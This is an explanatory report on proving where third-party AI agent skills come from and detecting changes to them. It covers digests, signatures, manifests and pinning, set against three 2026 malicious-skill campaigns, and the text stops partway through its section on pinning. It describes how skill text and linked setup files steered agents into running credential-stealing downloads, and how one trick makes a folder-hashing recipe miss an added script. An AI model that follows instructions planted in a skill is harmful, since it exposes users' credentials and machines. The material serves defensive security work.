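# Provenance and Tamper-Evidence for Third-Party Agent Skills

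## What is an agent skill, and what would a registry have to prove about it?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent is a language model working through a runtime, the program that loads its skills and carries out its tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 for its Claude models. Its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that a year later more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers had published about a million skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Jones's *Agent Skills* attributes the million to a single registry, skills.sh. GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*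 (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office, counts about 1.9 million skills indexed by directories that collect them from GitHub.

Many people install skills that strangers wrote. They find them through a registry, which is a service or index that lists skills for installation. Each skill in a registry has a publisher, the account or organisation that released it. Provenance is the record of where a skill came from. Tamper-evidence means that someone can detect a later change to the skill, which is weaker than preventing the change.

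### An example skill

Take an invented skill called invoice-reader, which extracts the supplier, date, total and tax from PDF invoices and writes them to a spreadsheet. It has three files:

```
invoice-reader/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── extract.py
└── references/
    └── tax-codes.md
```

The format requires only one file, SKILL.md. It opens with the frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields that must include a name and a description. The rest is free text. In invoice-reader, the text contains instructions for the agent to run extract.py on each invoice and to consult tax-codes.md for invoices from abroad.

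The Agent Skills *Specification* sets out three stages of loading. At startup, the agent receives the name and description of every installed skill, which takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When the agent judges that a task calls for invoice-reader, it reads the rest of SKILL.md into its context, the text available to the model as it works. It opens tax-codes.md only if it needs to. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent can also run a script without loading it, so the model may use the output of extract.py without ever reading its code.

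### From the author's repository to the agent's context

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) divides the life of a skill into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. Different people can alter invoice-reader in each phase.

The author creates the skill in a repository on GitHub, where git, a version-control system, stores every saved change as a commit. The author, any co-maintainer, and anyone who has stolen a password or access token from one of them can change any file. An outsider can propose a change, which takes effect once a maintainer accepts it.

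If a registry distributes its own copy of invoice-reader, the registry's operator or an intruder in its systems can also alter what users download. Many registries keep no copy and only list repository addresses. Nesbitt's review of skill registries and installers reports that for most skill formats, a "version" tends to mean whatever the repository's default branch holds at the time of download. One push from the author then changes what every later user receives under the same name, without the registry's involvement.

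Once the skill's folder is deployed to the user's disk, any program running under the user's account can usually edit it, including a script from another skill. The updater can also replace it. Nesbitt describes automatic updates on the next launch as common, and they almost always proceed without a new prompt even when the new version requests more access than the old one. An attacker can also displace invoice-reader without changing its files. The Agent Skills guide for runtime developers says that all existing implementations follow the convention that a skill in a project folder overrides the user's own skill of the same name. A user who downloads and opens someone else's project may get that project's invoice-reader instead. The guide suggests loading such skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

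Li and colleagues point out that, at execution, the runtime reads the files from disk without comparing them with the version the user approved. The approval is tied to the skill's identity, so an altered extract.py runs under the old approval. Outside parties can also influence what happens at execution without changing any of the three files in the folder. If SKILL.md tells the agent to fetch current tax rates from a web page, whoever controls the page can put text into the agent's context. If extract.py installs a PDF library without specifying a version, whoever publishes the library's next release supplies code that will run on the user's machine.

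### How a skill differs from a software package

A conventional software package for reading invoices would also come with written instructions, but those would be for people and would have no effect when the program ran. The text of a skill, by contrast, steers the agent. An attacker could add one sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address, and the agent might comply even if all the code in the folder was harmless. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Li and colleagues compare it with injection attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent by passing commands and data through separate channels. A skill has no separate channels, because the author's instructions and the material the agent reads while following them are all text in one context.

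Accounts differ slightly on where a skill's text goes. Nesbitt says the body joins the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Anthropic itself says that only the name and description go there, and that the agent reads the body later as a file. Either way, the description of invoice-reader is present in every session, even when nobody mentions an invoice, so a hostile sentence placed there can reach the model even if nobody uses the skill. It is less certain that the agent will obey, since Li and colleagues note that models have behaved differently under identical attacks.

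The other difference is how a skill can use permissions. A skill usually runs with whatever access the agent already has. Nesbitt observes that if a user has approved shell commands, file editing and network use for a session, every installed skill inherits all of them. Reading invoices requires very little of that access, but on a developer's laptop extract.py could probably read the developer's login keys too. Ordinary packages often run with the user's full privileges as well, but a skill's text can also direct the agent to use those privileges in ways that no script in the folder contains.

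ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on for language models that OpenAI shut down in April 2024, ran on their providers' servers and could perform only the operations in a declared list, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. The skill format lacks those limits, but anyone who can write instructions can use it.

The runtime determines how much access a skill gets. Griffiths (2026), writing for GitHub in *Build once, run on any agent*, notes that skill files are reusable but tools and permissions are specific to the host. Li and colleagues report that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a confined environment) on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its newer isolation modes. Two users with identical copies of invoice-reader can therefore face quite different risks, and no check of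 the files would reveal the difference.

### Four claims about a skill

Suppose the registry's page for invoice-reader carries a badge with the word "verified". A reader could take it to mean any of these:

1. This publisher released the skill.
2. These are its full contents.
3. It has not changed since publication.
4. It is safe.

Proof of the publisher ties a release to an account or organisation but doesn't show who wrote the text. The GW OSPO essay describes a scientific-writing skill with more than a hundred forks, which are copies that other people develop separately. Duncan Brown of Syracuse University turned one of them into a version for physicists and recorded the derivation in a history file. Brown is legitimately the publisher of a skill that is largely someone else's work. A fraudster who copied invoice-reader and released it from a new account would also be correctly recorded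 as the publisher of the copy. If a thief releases a version with the author's stolen credentials, the record will show the author's account.

Full contents means all three files, including the script, whereas a registry page might display only SKILL.md. Even a complete list covers only the files in the folder, and some skills refer the agent to instructions elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. Reading every file in one of those skills would not show a user everything the agent will read.

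Showing that a skill has not changed requires a record of its exact contents, made at publication and kept for comparison. Nesbitt finds that this record is mostly missing on the user's side. Where an installer keeps a lockfile, a record of what it installed, the file typically holds the skill's name and version but nothing about its bytes. Users are also likely to want more than a registry can show this way. If version 1.1 of invoice-reader adds a script, the registry can show that 1.1 is intact, but a user who reviewed only 1.0 has never seen that script.

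None of this proves that a skill is safe. A criminal can publish a malicious invoice-reader from a properly registered account, list every file and never change it again. A skill published in good faith can also fail. The GW OSPO essay discusses a skill for drawing up research budgets that contains rates with effective dates. After the rates expire, such a skill continues to produce confidently worded, well-formatted output from last year's rules. The tax-codes.md file in invoice-reader would become outdated in the same way if nobody changed it.

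Establishing that a skill is safe would require a precise, testable statement of what it should do, and Li and colleagues argue that the description field is far too loose for that. Users are also badly placed to judge because, as the GW OSPO essay puts it, the author has the domain expertise and the user, by design, needs less of it.

The first three claims are still worth proving because the usual safety advice depends on them. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any that come from elsewhere. A user cannot decide whether to trust a source without knowing who it is. An audit is of little use unless it covers all of the skill's files and those same files are the ones that later run.

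### Digest, signature, trust anchor and provenance attestation

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which anyone can run on a file. If one byte of extract.py changes, the digest changes, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same digest. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same script by comparing a few dozen characters. The check is reliable only if the expected digest comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the published digest will pass it.

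A signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the signed data. If the author signs the digests of all three files, a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly those digests, but not who the holder is.

That gap is why a verifier needs a trust anchor, a key or certificate that it accepts in advance and uses to judge all others. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a named party. For invoice-reader, the anchor might be the registry's own public key, shipped inside the installation tool. The tool accepts that key without verifying it, and every later check depends on it.

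A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where an artifact came from, such as its repository, commit and automated build workflow. PyPI (2026), the main public registry for Python packages, displays these attestations next to the files it hosts. One records that PyPI verified that a file with a particular checksum, or digest, came from a listed publisher. It names GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, as the signer and gives the date of PyPI's check. An attestation for invoice-reader could lead an investigator from the downloaded folder back to one commit in the author's repository, though that commit might itself be malicious.

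### The history of the format and what its specification records

Anthropic announced skills on 16 October 2025. Its engineers developed them while working on Claude Code, which handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for rival agents. On 18 December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard. The programmer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "heavily under-specified". He guessed that it would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had just set up under the Linux Foundation.

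The standard stayed with Anthropic for ten months, and the GW OSPO essay noted in August 2026 that the standard had no technical charter or release cycle. On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Agent Skills as one of four new projects, and Anthropic handed over the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Anthropic has proposed that they begin with versioned releases of the standard, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the standard had no version number at the time of the transfer. Anthropic's proposal does not include signing or digests.

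The specification, as it stood two days after the announcement, defines six frontmatter fields:

| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Up to 64 characters, matching the folder's name |
| description | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| license | No | A licence name or a reference to a licence file |
| compatibility | No | Intended product, required software, network needs |
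| metadata | No | Any pairs of text that the author chooses |
| allowed-tools | No | Tools that the skill may use without further approval (experimental) |

None of the frontmatter fields is for a signature or a digest, and none identifies the publisher in a way that anyone could check. The specification's own example includes an author and a version number, but these are free text under metadata, and anyone who copies the skill can keep or change them. The name has to match the folder but isn't reserved for one publisher, so any number of publishers can release a skill called invoice-reader. The standard's validation tool checks the frontmatter and the naming rules.

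An author could write digests of extract.py and tax-codes.md into the metadata field, though no runtime would be required to check them. SKILL.md could not contain its own digest, because adding the digest would change the file, so a digest of the whole skill has to be stored elsewhere.

One draft convention stores a skill's digest outside the skill, in an index file. Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* describes this file, which comes from an open proposal by the internet company Cloudflare. A website places the file at a fixed address to list the skills it offers. In version 0.2.0 of the draft, according to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, each entry has a name, type, description, web address and digest. An installer that reads the index can detect a download that does not match its entry. But if the index and the skill are on the same website, an intruder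 who can replace one can probably replace the other.

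## Which real attacks turned on who wrote a skill or on a later change to it?

Security companies reported three large campaigns of malicious skills during 2026. In ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills that were harmful from their first release. In a campaign on the registry skills.sh, an attacker published clean copies of real skills, then altered the copies after people began installing them. The attacker behind TrojanPony released "improved" versions of popular skills with a trojan inside, and later used a stolen credential to add the same malware to a real developer's repositories.

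The reports are detailed enough to estimate what different proofs would have changed in each case. One is the publisher's signature on a release. Another is a pinned digest, which the installer stores when the user first installs a skill and later checks the files against. A third is a transparency log, a public, append-only record of releases whose operator cannot remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence.

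### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

ClawHub is the official skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. In *ClawHavoc* (1 February 2026), the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. Their documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to first install a helper program, which was malware that stole passwords and other credentials.

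Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and the start of mass uploading to 31 January, when seven attackers released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

Antiy put the total at 1,184 malicious packages on 5 February, more than three times Koi's figure. The totals differ partly because Koi examined the skills on offer at the time of its audit, whereas Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, which still held packages that the operators had taken down. Mass uploading also began only a day before Koi published, so many of the packages in Antiy's count probably arrived after Koi's audit. OpenSourceMalware updated its early report, *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* (2026), on 2 and 3 February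 as more malicious skills appeared. By 16 February Koi had raised its own total to 824, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

The figure of 1,184 includes removed packages, so dividing it by the size of the catalogue would not give a meaningful share. The count in the first Koi audit is 12% of the catalogue, and the later total is about 8%. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first weeks.

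Koi and Antiy both describe the malicious skills in ClawHavoc as new, and Antiy traces them to 12 accounts. Some other reports say the attackers also silently replaced existing skills with malicious versions, but neither Koi nor Antiy reports this. The three samples Antiy analyzes are all at version 1.0.0, as one would expect if they were malicious from the start. The earliest malicious skill on Antiy's timeline was at version 1.0.1, so it may have had an earlier version, but it also came from one of the 12 accounts.

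Other accounts connect the campaign with CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Antiy lists the flaw as a separate event in its timeline, fixed on 30 January, and says the campaign exploited no zero-day vulnerability (a flaw still unknown to the developers). The attackers did not need one because they persuaded users to install the malware themselves.

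Signing would have changed little, because the owner of hightower6eu could have validly signed all 677 of that account's packages. Impersonation is the exception. Koi found 29 skills with names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, including clawhubb, cllawhub and clawhub itself. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* attributes the clawhub skill to a user called zaycv and says it posed as the official tool for managing skills. If ClawHub's operators had signed the real tool, and if installers had known to expect their key, the impostor would have failed the check. The impostor disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, but Snyk found a variant, clawdhub1, still available with nearly 100 installs.

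Reliable records of who published what can also speed up a clean-up. Two accounts released 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, so an operator could have removed nine-tenths of them by acting against those accounts. However, ClawHub already recorded the account behind each upload, and better proof of the publisher would not have helped until somebody acted on it. On 5 February, Antiy could still reach all 60 packages from a third account, moonshine-100rze, with 14,285 downloads in total.

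A pinned digest would only have confirmed that a user still had the malicious files from the first installation. Trend Micro, a security company that studied the same malware, found that attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub and to a second registry, SkillsMP. Digests might have been more useful to other registries, since a registry can automatically refuse any file whose digest matches one that another registry has removed. But changing a single byte of a file defeats that check, and these attackers were already producing variants in bulk. Many of the names on Koi's list differ only in a random ending.

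A transparency log would not have blocked an upload either, but it would have kept an entry for every release, including the removed ones, and the researchers could have reconciled their counts against it. Anyone watching the log on 31 January would also have seen one account release 354 skills, although an ordinary public feed of new releases would have shown the same thing.

### The skills.sh campaign, July 2026

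The web-hosting company Vercel owns the registry skills.sh. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes patience as the trick in this campaign. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the detailed chronology. Zenity's researchers noticed the skills on 1 August while testing a large batch for a conference talk.

On 2 July the attacker, using a GitHub account called karli-paperclip, created a GitHub organisation named getpaperclipai, imitating paperclipai, the publisher of a popular AI tool called Paperclip. The attacker then copied the whole Paperclip repository into it, including a set of useful skills. By 5 July the copied skills had begun to collect installs on skills.sh, and their files were still identical to the originals. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but did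 not change the skills.

On 11 July, a single commit changed the skills by adding identical copies of a new file, setup-installation.md, in seven places. The file looked like a guide to installing Paperclip, but one of its commands downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched the machine for login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens, and sent what it found to the attacker.

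The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a user who read only SKILL.md would not have seen the harmful command. It was in a setup file that the agent was instructed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so the format's staged loading kept it out of sight until then. Some skills also directed the agent to another skill in the family, which pointed to its own setup file. A digest of the first skill's folder would not have covered the second skill's.

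By 2 August the install counters for the family totalled more than 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected. The registry counts installs rather than users, so the same user can appear many times. The total also combines several skills from one repository that referred to one another, and it includes installs from days when the files were clean. In a press release dated 6 August, Zenity (2026) mentions a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs that went undetected for several months. That is presumably a different case, because the Paperclip copies were on skills.sh for only four weeks.

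A pinned digest would have helped people who installed the skills before 11 July. Their installer would have detected that the files had changed, and it could have refused the update or asked the user to review it. Most users probably installed the skills after the change, though the exact number is uncertain. On 11 July the most popular of the skills had 7,800 installs on the registry's 24-hour trending list, and by early August individual skills had close to 300,000 installs each. A digest pinned by these later users would have matched the malicious version.

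The press release also describes a skill that uninstalled skill-creator, which Anthropic supplies with Claude, and took its place without notifying the user. A pinned digest would have been better suited to this attack. A runtime that compared skill-creator with a stored digest before loading it would have found the substitution, provided that the malicious skill could not also edit the digest.

Signatures on the Paperclip copies would have been valid both before and after 11 July, because the same attacker controlled the account throughout. Signatures could have exposed the copies only if the real Paperclip developers had signed their own skills and the installer had known which key to expect. Otherwise, users would have had to notice for themselves that the signer, getpaperclipai, was the wrong organisation.

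A log would have recorded the date of the change and the digests before and after it. Zenity Labs reconstructed the sequence from commits in the attacker's repository, skills.sh records and snapshots in the Internet Archive. GitHub and Vercel removed the repositories and listings within 12 hours of the researchers' report. Even after the removal, a log would have let users who knew the digest of their copy look up which version they had received.

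The same attacker also tried Python packages, with much less success. A malicious package reached PyPI on 13 July, and outside researchers spotted it in under two hours. They caught a second on 20 July within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. Closer monitoring of PyPI appears to explain the difference, because the packages and the skills ran closely related malware and sent stolen data to the same address.

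The second package also shows that a provenance record can be accurate without leading to the package's actual source code. Its public repository contained harmless source code for a command-line tool, but the automated workflow did not build the package from that code. It downloaded a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and sent it to PyPI through trusted publishing, in which a short-lived credential proves which workflow is running. Any attestation based on that credential would have correctly identified the repository and the workflow, but anyone who followed it to the repository would have read a different program from the one in the package.

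### Payloads outside the skill

For Mac users, the fake helper in ClawHavoc began with a paste page, a page on a service where people post text or code. Antiy names two such services, glot.io and rentry.co. In the version Koi traced, SKILL.md contained a link to the page and instructions to copy a command from it into the Mac's terminal. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server, and the script downloaded and ran the malware. Trend Micro found that agents could pass the fake setup requirement on to their users.

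Everything the link led to was outside the published skill, so the attackers could have replaced a harmless command with a harmful one after a review without changing the digest of SKILL.md. The publisher's signature would have stayed valid, and a log of releases would have contained no new entry. Neither Koi nor Antiy reports that the attackers did this. Antiy did find several versions of the malware, which differed mainly in the kinds of file they stole.

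In other skills the download happened without the user's involvement. One called better-polymarket contained working code for searching a prediction market, but a line about 180 lines into the file fetched a command from a server and executed it each time the agent ran a search. When Koi queried the server, the server returned a command that would have given the attacker live control of the machine. A reviewer who read the whole file could have found the line but not predicted what the server would return later.

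The setup file in the skills.sh campaign relied on the same arrangement. Zenity Labs captured several responses from the attacker's server, and each contained the same 10,035-byte program, but the attacker could have replaced it at any time without changing the skills. According to Zenity, more than 30% of the dangerous skills in its wider research used Claude Code or OpenClaw to fetch files from an attacker's server and run them.

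An honest author can narrow this gap by writing the expected digest of each download into the skill and having the script reject anything else, but a malicious author has no reason to do so. A registry could require these checks and reject any skill that downloads and runs a file without comparing it to a digest written in the skill, whoever signed it. Proof of origin cannot replace such a rule, because the rule restricts what a skill may contain.

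### TrojanPony, July to November 2026

AIR Security, a company that studies threats to AI agents, reported the TrojanPony attack on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarizes the company's findings in detail. From July, a GitHub account called 0xwilliamortiz published copies of well-known skills and plugins, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies did everything the originals did, which gave users little reason to suspect them, but also installed MopsStealer, a Windows trojan that can download further components for stealing credentials.

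AIR found 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November. Not all of them contained skills. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, breaks the total down as follows:

- 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills
- 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI
- 20 legitimate repositories that the attacker had altered
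- 3 fraudulent AI desktop applications

The original account had disappeared by then, but the forks remained. Each fork is under a different account or name, so blocking the first publisher would have missed them. Checking for the malicious file's digest could have found every unmodified copy under any name, but it would have missed later builds. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the attacker had enlarged the malicious file by November to make it harder to detect.

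The malware arrived as two files in the skill's folder. One was the genuine updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor, under a new name. Its digital signature was still valid because the attacker had not changed its contents. The other was a malicious library called libcurl.dll, which the updater loaded from the same folder when it started. The library then configured Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain folders, and installed the trojan. This happened at installation in ponytail-improved, and every time the agent used the skill's main function in agents-council.

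The Notepad++ developers' signature covered the updater but not the library beside it. A user or scanner that checked only the updater would have found a valid signature and learned nothing about the library. A signed manifest, which lists every file in a skill with its digest, would have covered both files. If the real author of ponytail had signed one, a comparison with it would have shown that the updater and the library were additions. The attacker could also have signed a complete manifest for ponytail-improved, so the user would still have needed to know whose signature to look for.

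Other signals on the registry page were misleading. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, reported that skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail on 29 November, with a "pass" from each of three security scanners. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 GitHub stars between them and had appeared on lists of popular projects, according to *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The researchers suspected the attacker had bought the stars.

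In November the attacker obtained a GitHub access token, a credential that lets software act for an account, and used it to add the malware to the 20 legitimate repositories. All belonged to one developer, Akagi201, and the best known, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated workflow that sent secrets from the developer's build system to a Telegram chat.

If a thief took over a trusted skill in the same way, its publisher and provenance records would still look genuine. A pinned digest would protect existing users until they accepted the new version. A signature would help if the author kept the signing key on a separate device the thief could not reach. It would help much less if a workflow in the repository signed each release automatically, because a thief who could change workflows might get the malicious version signed too.

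A log helps more against a stolen credential than against the other attacks, because the real owner knows which releases are genuine. AIR advised people who had run the malware to replace their credentials from a clean device and to check GitHub's security log for commits or workflows they had not made. Only the account's owner can see that log, and GitHub controls it. With a public log, authors could be alerted to every release in their name, and users could check whether the registry had shown everyone the same release.

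### Attack against proof

The table assumes that signatures, digests and log entries cover every file in a skill's folder.

| Attack | Publisher's signature | Pinned digest | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the first release (ClawHavoc) | Valid, in the attacker's name | Matches the malicious files | Preserves a record after removal |
| Imitation of a known publisher (all three) | Fails only if the installer expects the real publisher's key | Matches the imitation | Lets the real publisher look for imitations |
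| Clean at first, altered later (skills.sh) | Valid before and after | Reveals the change to earlier users | Dates the change |
| Payload behind a link (ClawHavoc, skills.sh) | Does not cover the payload | Stays the same | Contains no new entry |
| Malicious file beside a signed program (TrojanPony) | Covers both files, but the attacker can sign them | Reveals the file only if it is a later addition | Lists both files |
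| Release with a stolen token (as in TrojanPony) | Missing or invalid if the thief cannot use the key | Reveals the change to earlier users | Can alert the real owner |

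## How can anyone see what is in a skill and check that it has not changed?

A skill is a folder, so detecting a change requires a digest of the whole folder as well as of each file. The Agent Skills format does not define a folder digest, and installer developers have written several incompatible ways to compute one. The usual method is to hash each file, list the hashes in a fixed order, and hash the list.

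### A folder digest for invoice-reader

Suppose that each of the three files in invoice-reader contains one word and a line break: "foo" in SKILL.md, "hello" in tax-codes.md and "bar" in extract.py. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, which tools usually print as 64 hexadecimal characters. The list for the folder looks like this:

```
SKILL.md                 644  b5bb9d8014a0f9b1d61e21e796d78dccdf1352f23cd32812f4850b878ae4944c
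references/tax-codes.md  644  5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03
scripts/extract.py       755  7d865e959b2466918c9863afca942d0fb89d7c9ac0c99bafc3749504ded97730
```

Each line gives a file's path, mode and digest. The mode is the file's Unix permissions. Here 644 marks an ordinary file, and 755 marks one that a user can run as a program. The manual for a checksum tool at ahti.space shows the same digest for a file containing "foo", and readers can reproduce all three digests with the standard command sha256sum.

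This list is the skill's manifest. The folder digest, D, is the digest of the manifest:

```
h(i)    = SHA-256(bytes of file i)
line(i) = path(i) + separator + mode(i) + separator + h(i) + line break
D       = SHA-256(line(1) + line(2) + ... + line(n)), with the lines sorted by path
```

Anyone who has the folder can rebuild the manifest and recompute D. An installer needs to store only D to recognise the folder later, but the manifest is worth keeping because it shows which file changed.

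Two tools get the same D only if they follow exactly the same rules, including how they sort file names. SKILL.md comes first above because computers store capital letters as lower numbers than lowercase ones. A dictionary-style sort would put it last and give a different D for identical files. Go's *dirhash* (2026), the Go programming language's folder-hashing package, sorts by the stored numbers. The code in Skills CLI's *Lock files*, part of the documentation for Vercel's skill installer, uses a language-aware comparison that sorts in dictionary order.

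A recipe must also mark where one item ends and the next begins. The Skills CLI code hashes each path followed by the file's contents, with nothing between them. A folder whose only file is named "a" and contains "bc" produces the same input, "abc", as a folder whose only file is named "ab" and contains "c". Both folders therefore have the digest ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad.

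An attacker could exploit this. Suppose tax-codes.md ended with the words "scripts/clean.py" followed by program code, which would be harmless as text in a reference document. A later version could cut those lines from tax-codes.md and put the code in a real script called scripts/clean.py. The hash function would receive the same bytes, so the digest would not change, although the folder would now contain a new program.

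NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training models across several organisations, adds a zero byte after each path and each file's contents when it hashes a skill. That stops the trick for ordinary text, but a file can contain zero bytes too. Hashing each file separately first, as in the formula above, is safer because every digest has the same length. The Go recipe does this and also forbids line breaks in file names, so a file name cannot add a false line to the list.

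Mistakes in a hashing recipe are easy to miss because the output always looks plausible. jjlin (2021), in *x/mod/sumdb/dirhash*, reported that Go's documentation illustrated its recipe with a command that hashed only the sorted list of file names. That command would have produced the same digest after any edit that did not change the file names. The error was in the documentation, not in Go's code.

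### Editing, adding and renaming files

Each of these changes to the tiny invoice-reader produces a different list, and therefore a different D:

| Change | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the line in extract.py from "bar" to "test" | The digest in the third line becomes f2ca1bb6c7e907d06dafe4687e579fce76b37e4e93b7605022da52e6ccc26fd2 |
| Someone adds scripts/setup.sh, containing "foo" | A fourth line appears, with the same digest as SKILL.md |
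| Someone renames tax-codes.md to rates.md | The path in the second line changes, but the digest stays the same |

The third case shows why the list must include paths. An agent finds files by name, so an attacker who swapped the names of two files could change what the agent reads without changing either file's contents.

Added files are the easiest change to miss. In the example from ahti.space, a checklist holds the digests of two files, and the tool reports a failure when someone edits one of them. But such a checklist covers only the files it lists, so if an attacker added a new file to the folder, every listed file would still pass. The verifier has to make a new list of the files in the folder and compare it with the checklist in both directions.

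A new file can do harm even if nothing else in the skill mentions it. If extract.py uses Python's standard csv module to write the spreadsheet, an attacker can put a file called csv.py in the same folder. Python looks in the script's folder first, so it would load the attacker's file instead, and extract.py would still match its original digest.

Alfred and Bob (2026) report a small test of these checks in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*. They hashed 60 installed skills, plugins and other packages on one machine, then tried ten cases, including an added line of instructions, a new script, a deleted skill and an edit that kept the file's size and faked its timestamp. The check gave the correct result in all ten, including one where the folder had not changed. Their older scanner, which looks only at configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, missed every planted change they tried it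 on.

Their check runs once a day and sends an alert without blocking anything, so an altered skill could run for most of a day before anyone was alerted. Checking the digest each time the runtime loads the skill would remove most of that delay. Their scan takes about six seconds for 60 units, which suggests that checking a single skill would take very little time.

### Details that break or weaken the check

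Differences in line endings cause false alarms. Windows traditionally ends a line with two characters where Linux and macOS use one, and git can convert between them when it copies files out of a repository. The converted text looks the same on screen but has a different digest. Even a missing line break at the end of a file changes the digest. Without one, "foo" has the digest 2c26b46b68ffc68ff99b453c1d30413413422d706483bfa0f98a5e886266e7ae, which looks nothing like the value for SKILL.md above. A tool could convert all line endings before hashing, but it would then treat two different files as the same. A simpler fix is for the publisher to turn the conversion off or distribute the skill as an archive.

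An archive packs the folder into one file. Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (2026), the draft convention behind the website index described earlier, specifies a digest of the archive's raw bytes, which covers everything inside, including file modes and links. After the installer unpacks the archive, though, nobody can recompute that digest from the folder, because packing the same files again can produce different timestamps or compression. So an installer should check the archive when it arrives and calculate a folder digest for later checks.

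A symbolic link is an entry that points to another file, which may be anywhere on the machine. If a hashing tool follows the link, the digest can depend on a file outside the skill. If the tool skips links, as the example command in Go's documentation does, an attacker can add one without changing the digest. Alfred and Bob record the link's target as text and never follow it. Their check caught a planted case in which a link to a file of secrets replaced an ordinary file. However, their digest covers only the target's path, not its contents. Cloudflare's draft requires installers to reject links that lead outside the skill's folder. Few skills are likely to need links, so a registry could reasonably refuse them all.

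Neither the Go recipe nor the Skills CLI recipe includes the executable flag, which is the difference between modes 644 and 755. Somebody could therefore make a data file directly executable without changing either digest. The danger is modest because an agent can run extract.py through Python whether or not the flag is set. Including the mode would also require a special rule for Windows, which does not store it in the same way. The general folder-indexing tool dir-signature marks executable files and symbolic links in its list.

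Running a skill can also create files. If extract.py loads a second Python file from the skill's folder, Python saves a compiled copy in a subfolder called \_\_pycache\_\_, and a strict check will then fail even without an attack. NVFlare leaves that subfolder out of its digest. But Python normally runs the compiled copy if it appears to match the source, so a malicious program could plant a false one there without changing the digest. Skills CLI leaves out any folder called node\_modules, where JavaScript packages are usually stored, so a change to code there would also go undetected. Installers can avoid the problem by keeping the skill in a read-only folder and sending generated files elsewhere.

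The most serious weakness is an option to ignore files added after signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for AI models that lists every file with its digest and covers the list with one signature. NVIDIA uses this format for skills. In *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, NVIDIA explains that strict verification should fail if someone adds a file after signing, and recommends it for production releases. The same page documents a setting, `--ignore-unsigned-files`, that turns this protection off.

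Yet the example commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its verified skills include that setting. A user who copied them would detect an edit to extract.py but not the addition of csv.py beside it. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for the company's signed Granite models, gives a command that ignores only the .git folder and the .gitattributes file and keeps the check strict for everything else.

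### Pinning a name, a tag, a commit or a digest

Pinning means recording which release a user accepted, so that an installer can later ask for the same one. The protection depends on what the installer records:

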